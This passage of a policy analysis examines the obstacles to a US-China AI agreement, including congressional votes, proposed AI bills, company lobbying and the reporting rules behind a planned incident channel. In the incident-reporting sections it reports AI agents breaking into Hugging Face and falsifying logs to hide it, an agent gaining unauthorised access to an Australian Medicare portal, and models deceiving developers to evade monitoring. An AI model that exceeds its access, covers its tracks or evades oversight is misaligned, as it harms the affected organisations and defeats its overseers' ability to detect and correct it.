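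In November Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick quarrelled over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips. American investigators suspect it of diverting some of them to China, though Megaspeed has said there is "no evidence" of this. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about the company in the White House Situation Room. On 13 November Bessent said publicly that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export blacklist for months, but "Commerce has the pen" (Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). Commerce added the company to the list ten days later.

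Trump explained that one of the two men "wants to be friendly with China, and one wants to have a blow-up". He said Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a blow-up, and that he wouldn't fire him, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. So Bessent, who runs the dialogue with Beijing, wanted the tougher measure, and Treasury can't be assumed to favor a deal or Commerce to oppose one. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

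Four agencies spent months failing to get a fifth to blacklist one company, and any AI agreement could meet similar resistance. If Bessent promised Vice Premier He Lifeng that American developers would secure their model weights, Lutnick's officials would probably have to write the rules, and they could stall. Putnam's broad idea of ratification includes the cooperation of agencies like Lutnick's. Trump could easily end such a delay if he cared enough to intervene.

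Congress may take away a concession that Trump could offer Beijing. Members of both parties want the annual defence bill to limit chip sales, and Lau and colleagues report that the House leaders of both parties support this. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Better access to chips is probably among the concessions Beijing would value most. If the ban became law, Trump could truthfully say that he had no power to grant that access, which would help him if he wanted to refuse it but would be a problem if he needed it to close a deal.

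### Counting votes

Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). They lead the House 260 to 173 after a Minnesota recount ended on 3 December (CBS News, *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December.

The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes yes.

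| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster, a delaying tactic, in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Consent to a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 30 and 11 |

Trump's support would change the number of Republican votes needed more than the election did. If he signed a deal and asked Congress for a law to carry it out, four Republican senators would be enough. If he vetoed the law, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Before the election he said that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he has since said he might work with Democrats on healthcare (The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026)).

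The Democrats might not all vote yes, either. The National Law Review points out that they disagree about licensing, liability and taxation of AI companies. A deal would also worry them because carrying it out would give more power over AI companies to an administration that, as a federal judge found in August, had punished Anthropic for criticising it.

Congress could make a deal easier to approve by extending to AI the guaranteed yes-or-no vote that it first gave trade deals in 1974. Senators can't filibuster such a vote, so a deal would need only a simple majority. The last law that gave trade deals this vote lapsed in 2021. A similar law for AI would itself need 60 votes in the Senate, but senators might find it easier to agree on a procedure than on terms nobody has negotiated yet. Supporters could also attach an AI measure to a bill that Trump would hate to veto, such as the defence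 bill.

Public opinion helps them somewhat. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. But someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity prices hasn't endorsed an agreement with Xi Jinping, and might well dislike one.

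From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and subpoena executives and documents without Trump's signature, and Beijing will be able to read whatever the committees publish. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

### The bills

Several members of Congress have proposed the powers over AI companies that existing law lacks.

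| Proposal | What the government could order or forbid | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Jay Obernolte, Republican; Lori Trahan, Democrat) | Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk"; developers would have to report incidents and accept independent audits | Introduced in the House, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties; Trahan is rewriting it |
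| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu, Democrat; Nathaniel Moran, Republican) | Developers would have to be able to shut their systems down; Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders, independent; Greg Casar, Democrat) | No training of advanced models, and no release of finished ones, until a new federal department has staff and safety rules; a ban on superintelligence | Introduced in both houses in September and sent to committees |
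| Human Control Over AI Act (Ro Khanna, Democrat) | No models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, until federal safeguards exist | Khanna reportedly plans to introduce it |
| Testing bill (Josh Hawley, Republican; Richard Blumenthal, Democrat) | The Energy Department would run a programme to test advanced models for risks such as loss of control | Lacked enough support for a vote in September |

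This Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will have to start again.

In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another House bill, and Politico reported that Trahan's new draft would add audits of recursive self-improvement. House members from both parties also set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write and advance bills. Committee politics could slow these efforts. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take business from their own committees.

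The FRONTIER Act is the bipartisan proposal that comes closest to what a deal would need. Its emergency power covers development and internal use, which export law hardly touches, but the Commerce Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. An agreed limit on computing power would apply to every large training run, including many that looked safe. A company ordered to stop under the Act could therefore argue that its model exceeded the limit but posed no such risk. The Kill Switch Act is narrower still, because Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a catastrophic incident.

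The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to training. The Standard explains that the Act's pause covers models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and that people who recklessly break some of its rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Act's threshold is a tenth of California's. The largest Chinese model released by late October used about twice the Act's threshold, so American companies couldn't legally have trained an equivalent during the pause.

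The pause would not depend on any promise from China, so if Congress imposed it before a deal, Beijing would have less reason to offer anything in return. A law designed to carry out an agreement would instead give officials standing power to limit training and let them lift the limits if China stopped complying.

### What the companies want

Frontier developers aren't all on the same side. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing the development of the most advanced models, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. Trump pushed back against the industry leaders who wanted more oversight, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). He was especially harsh about Amodei, but after dinner with him he said their views were only "a little bit different".

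Other parts of the industry have spent heavily to oppose strict regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes strict state rules and prefers a light national framework. Meta set up its own funds to support state politicians friendly to AI. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's position is unclear, because the company asks Washington for binding rules while its president helps fund a campaign against some of the strictest ones.

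It isn't clear how much this money achieved. The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and one of the new senators, Abdul El-Sayed, wants to ban superintelligence.

Nvidia has as much at stake as the American companies that train frontier models. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A limit on training could cut demand for chips everywhere, so Nvidia has good reason to oppose one unless the deal also reopens the Chinese market.

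Company support widens the American win-set by giving Republicans political cover. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, told Roll Call that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself and that Congress "could codify some of" the results. Company support also makes lawsuits less likely. As long as companies cooperate, a president can achieve more than his legal powers alone would allow.

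An agreement with China may also win support that a purely American law couldn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would lose 3 by slowing down alone and lose 1 if only American developers slowed down. If Chinese developers slowed down too, it would gain 1, because it could spend less on the race and more on safety. The developer would lobby against an American limit but support the same limit in a deal that China kept. If it thinks China will comply with probability *p*, it values the deal at 2*p* - 1, which is positive only when *p* is above 50%. A company that asks for a global slowdown can therefore oppose an actual agreement if it doesn't trust the monitoring.

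Companies can also narrow the win-set by threatening to move their work elsewhere. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI law, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Trump would probably take such a threat seriously. He told Time that he was "not happy" about a large Google facility in Finland, and that data centres the United States refused would be built elsewhere.

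An AI company would find it hard to leave the United States. It would need chips, electricity and staff in the new country, and export law is strongest when a company wants to send model weights or advanced chips abroad. The company could more easily carry out a threat to cancel data centres in the United States, and that threat might frighten a president who has said "We're making a lot of money with that industry."

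### What outsiders know about Beijing

Xi has called for human control of AI several times, most recently in Shenzhen. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that countries should share governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These statements commit him to little. A Chinese developer could agree that AI should stay under human control without changing its next training run. "Human control" might also refer partly to the Party's control over what chatbots tell people, which Beijing already enforces.

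Xi's remarks to his own officials are somewhat better evidence, because he had less reason to make them for foreigners' benefit. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. However, state media published those remarks, so he knew foreigners would read them.

Several scientists and policy scholars close to the Chinese government have pressed for AI safety. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's best-known computer scientist, has signed joint statements with Western researchers warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, has led a government committee of experts on AI governance. They can evidently get officials to listen, but there is no public case of such advisers stopping a Chinese company from training or releasing a model.

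The institutions that gain from speed are easier to identify. China's foreign ministry has rejected a slowdown. The State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Provinces want data centres, and Alibaba and DeepSeek want to catch up with OpenAI. Not all of these interests conflict with a training limit. A planning official who has to get AI into factories and hospitals could meet much of his target with existing models, so he would lose less from a limit than Alibaba's researchers would.

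Who would object to a deal depends largely on where it sets the limit. If both countries stopped at their current level, China would stay behind, and officials who have promised to catch up would object. If both accepted a ceiling of 10^26 operations, Chinese companies could keep growing until they reached it, but the leading American companies have probably passed it already and would have to cut back. That difference might appeal to Beijing, but it would lead Washington to refuse the deal.

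All of this is partly guesswork. American disputes leave a public record of votes, donations and angry interviews, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say who opposed what before Xi spoke in Shenzhen. Chinese negotiators could invent a domestic obstacle to get better terms, and American negotiators would struggle to tell. The Americans could also underestimate a real obstacle, such as resistance from a ministry that would have to enforce the deal.

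### "The other side has no rules"

People often suggest that each government uses the other's supposed freedom from rules as an excuse not to bind its own companies. The American half is easy to document. Trump told CBS that he didn't want to fall behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. He was wrong about public chatbots, which generally need approval before launch in China but not in the United States. He was closer to the truth about training, but the United States doesn't require permission for that either.

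Mike Johnson, the outgoing Speaker of the House, made a stronger version of the argument in September, when he said Congress couldn't impose a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China." His argument works even if China regulates AI, as long as Chinese companies would keep training while American ones stopped. That is a reasonable worry, since Chinese models are only months behind. It is also a reason for both countries to stop together, although Johnson concluded that companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to.

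There is much less evidence for the Chinese half of the claim, that Chinese officials justify light AI rules by pointing to lax American ones. If Zhang is right that regulators have gone easy on AI to help Chinese companies compete, they have a motive for light rules, but that doesn't show they use this justification. Chinese officials complain in public more about American chip controls than about the lack of American AI laws.

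A deal that bound both countries would test politicians' claim that they oppose limits on AI companies only because the other country has none. If the claim is true, good evidence that the other country had accepted limits should change their minds.

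## The AI incident channel as a test case

A government can't warn another country about an AI incident that nobody has reported to it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would therefore each need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree when to notify each other and would probably need technical staff to run the channel they announced in September 2026.

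### What counts as serious

Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for the same article, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that copied a hospital's patient records without disrupting its operations would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

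If every unauthorised login counts as an incident, officials may get so many alerts that they stop reading them carefully, but if only serious harm counts, the warning comes after the damage.

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in The Tribune, argues that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like. In 1971 the two governments also promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They owned the weapons, so they didn't depend on a company to report one missing.

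Bessent said in his November speech that the AI channel would let each side quickly report serious incidents involving its own models. That settles which government should call first, but what the companies must tell their governments depends on domestic rules.

| Rule or request | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
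| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| US law on critical infrastructure | The organisation that suffers the incident | The federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours, once the final rule applies |
| House Democrats' request | Five frontier developers | Congress | 48 hours after detection |
| China's incident-reporting measures | Operators of networks | Usually the provincial internet regulator | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

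### From an American company to Washington

California's deadline matters less than its definition of an incident. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gets at the model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
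- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done. California said the hack didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A California Assembly analysis of the state's AI safety bill had said its reporting system would ensure that officials tracked "severe or high-risk events". The hack looks high-risk by any ordinary standard, but a law that mostly requires reports only after injuries or enormous losses can easily miss such an event.

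The law also requires little detail in the report. The company has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it was using the model internally. It doesn't specifically have to say which country the victim is in. The state office "may" send the report to the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but it doesn't have to.

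New York will require faster reporting. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered incidents that a company reasonably believes have happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final version kept the 72-hour deadline but moved some key definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a hack that California doesn't count may not count in New York either. The report will contain the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

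Federal law mostly puts the duty to report an incident on the victim. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Congress delayed this requirement until CISA issues a final rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so. Under the Act, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to report it, but the company that built the agent probably wouldn't. Securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but only if it endangers their own systems or data.

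The House Democrats' request is broader. According to the National Law Review, they asked for reports of misalignment as well as safety incidents, so the request could cover an agent that misbehaved without hurting anyone. But it is only a request, and the reports would go to Congress, which doesn't run the channel. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed mandatory incident reporting, which could give the government the same information.

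None of these rules requires anyone to pass a developer's report to the Treasury, whose secretary leads the dialogue with Beijing. Anthropic promised in June to report malicious activity to the government, but that promise covers only one company and may not cover accidents caused by an AI agent. In an emergency, a developer would probably call a contact in Washington, which might work but would still depend on the company's goodwill.

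### From a Chinese company to Beijing

China has a faster and more centralised system. Its Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting took effect in November 2025. An ordinary company has four hours to report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. If the incident is major, the provincial office has an hour to tell the national one. Operators of critical infrastructure have an hour to tell their sector's regulator and the police. The measures set heavier penalties for companies that report late or hide an incident with serious consequences, and allow leniency for those that took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

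The thresholds are much lower than California's. A leak of more than a million people's personal information or direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) is enough to require a report, even if nobody is hurt.

The measures define an incident by its harm to networks, data and services, whether the cause is an attack, a software defect or a human mistake. An AI agent's misconduct can therefore count if it does enough damage. But the measures were written for operators reporting incidents on their own networks, and the harm has to affect the state, society or the economy, which presumably means China's. If DeepSeek's agent broke into a Chinese bank, the bank would have to report it. But DeepSeek could argue that it had nothing to report if the agent broke into an American bank and left DeepSeek's own systems intact.

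The AI-specific rules don't close this gap. The 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to report illegal content that their services produce and users who break the law using those services. An agent that misbehaves during an internal test fits neither category, and the measures exempt models not offered to the public. The state planning agency said in November that developers must disclose incidents, but the standards it promised have not yet been issued.

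### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American developer is testing how well an agent can hack. Someone has set up the test badly, so the agent reaches the open internet, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and copies some patient records. It damages nothing and harms no patients. Then suppose a Chinese developer's agent does the same to a hospital in Cleveland. In each case, a report of the incident could stop at any of five points.

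| What has to happen | American agent in Chengdu | Chinese agent in Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices | Could take months, especially if the agent hides its tracks | The same |
| The developer has to report it | Probably not under state law, because nobody was hurt | Doubtful, because the harm is abroad |
| National officials hear of it | The state office may forward a report but doesn't have to | The provincial office must quickly pass on a major incident |
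| They decide to call | No agreed threshold, and no published rule on who decides | No agreed threshold, and officials may treat the incident as secret |
| The other side answers and believes them | Beijing may suspect American spies | Washington may suspect Chinese state hackers |

If a patient in Chengdu died because the agent had shut something down, California's law would probably apply, since it has no requirement about where the victim is. For an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a public safety agency "with jurisdiction". The law was presumably not written with Chinese police in mind, so the company would more likely call the FBI, which would have to decide whether to tell the Treasury, the State Department or the White House.

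In both cases, the hospital has a clearer duty to report than the developer does. The government of the country where the break-in happened may therefore hear about it before the government that is supposed to give the warning. The first call on the channel could easily be to ask whether the other country's AI was responsible, rather than to give an alert.

That would still be useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. In November Bessent was already describing "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he heard that a Chinese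 agent was in the systems of a Cleveland hospital, he might suspect an attack before an accident.

To answer Beijing's question, American officials would have to ask each developer to search its logs, and a developer that feared a lawsuit might want to talk to its lawyers first. Chinese officials could probably get an answer from their companies the same day, but Washington would then have to decide whether to believe it.

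A channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. An AI channel between technical staff might survive a crisis better than one between ministers, though Triolo thought it would last only if the two sides could protect the sensitive information they exchanged.

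### From June to September in Australia

Voluntary reporting can be slow. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a government data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of the access in August and told the Australian government in September.

A legal deadline would have shortened only the second part of that delay. If OpenAI had owed Australia a report within 72 hours of discovering the access, the government would have heard about it in August. Even China's four-hour deadline couldn't have produced a report in June or July, because the company didn't yet know about the access. Something similar happened with Hugging Face, which disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible.

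Companies would therefore have to monitor their agents as well as report on them. OpenAI now seems to agree. It has asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Chengdu agent's conduct would fit that description even though it injured nobody. California would also have to make developers report what they find. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) similarly concludes that the state still needs to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

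OpenAI did eventually tell Australia, which is an American ally. It would have more reason to hesitate before reporting a break-in in China, where it doesn't offer its models, because a detailed report could show Beijing how OpenAI's agents get past security systems. A Chinese developer would have the same worry about Washington. Both companies would probably want their own government's approval before reporting, which could add to the delay.

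### Is a hotline too easy?

A sceptic could reasonably object that we won't learn much from the channel about whether either government can control its companies. Reporting requires little of companies, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about shallow treaties applies. The two governments may also never agree to anything more demanding. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

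Reporting carries some risk, though. A developer that reports that its agent broke into a hospital's computer systems gives evidence to prosecutors and the hospital's lawyers. A government that passes the report on admits that one of its companies broke into another country's infrastructure. Either might prefer to wait and hope that nobody traces the agent.

The channel tests whether a government has the basic machinery to enforce a limit on training. Both the channel and such a limit require a legal duty that applies to every developer, an office that receives the reports, people who understand them, and a way to reach whoever speaks to the other government. If Washington can't get a report from a company in San Francisco to the Treasury within a few days, it is hard to believe that it could supervise a training limit. A working channel would be much weaker evidence that it could, because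 it wouldn't show that a company would obey an order that cost it billions of dollars.

The governments could test the channel without waiting for an accident. American and Soviet operators regularly sent test messages over their hotline. Washington and Beijing could similarly pick a developer without warning, give it the details of an imaginary break-in and time how long the alert took to reach the other capital. This would show whether people knew whom to call, but it wouldn't test the company's honesty, because a company that knows it is in a drill has no reason to hide anything.

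Washington could fix part of its own system with a federal rule that requires developers to report break-ins by their agents, even when nobody is injured, and sends the reports to the officials who run the channel. Companies could avoid reporting twice because SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict and is intended to address catastrophic risk. Beijing could do much the same by amending its incident measures to cover harm that a Chinese company's agent causes abroad.
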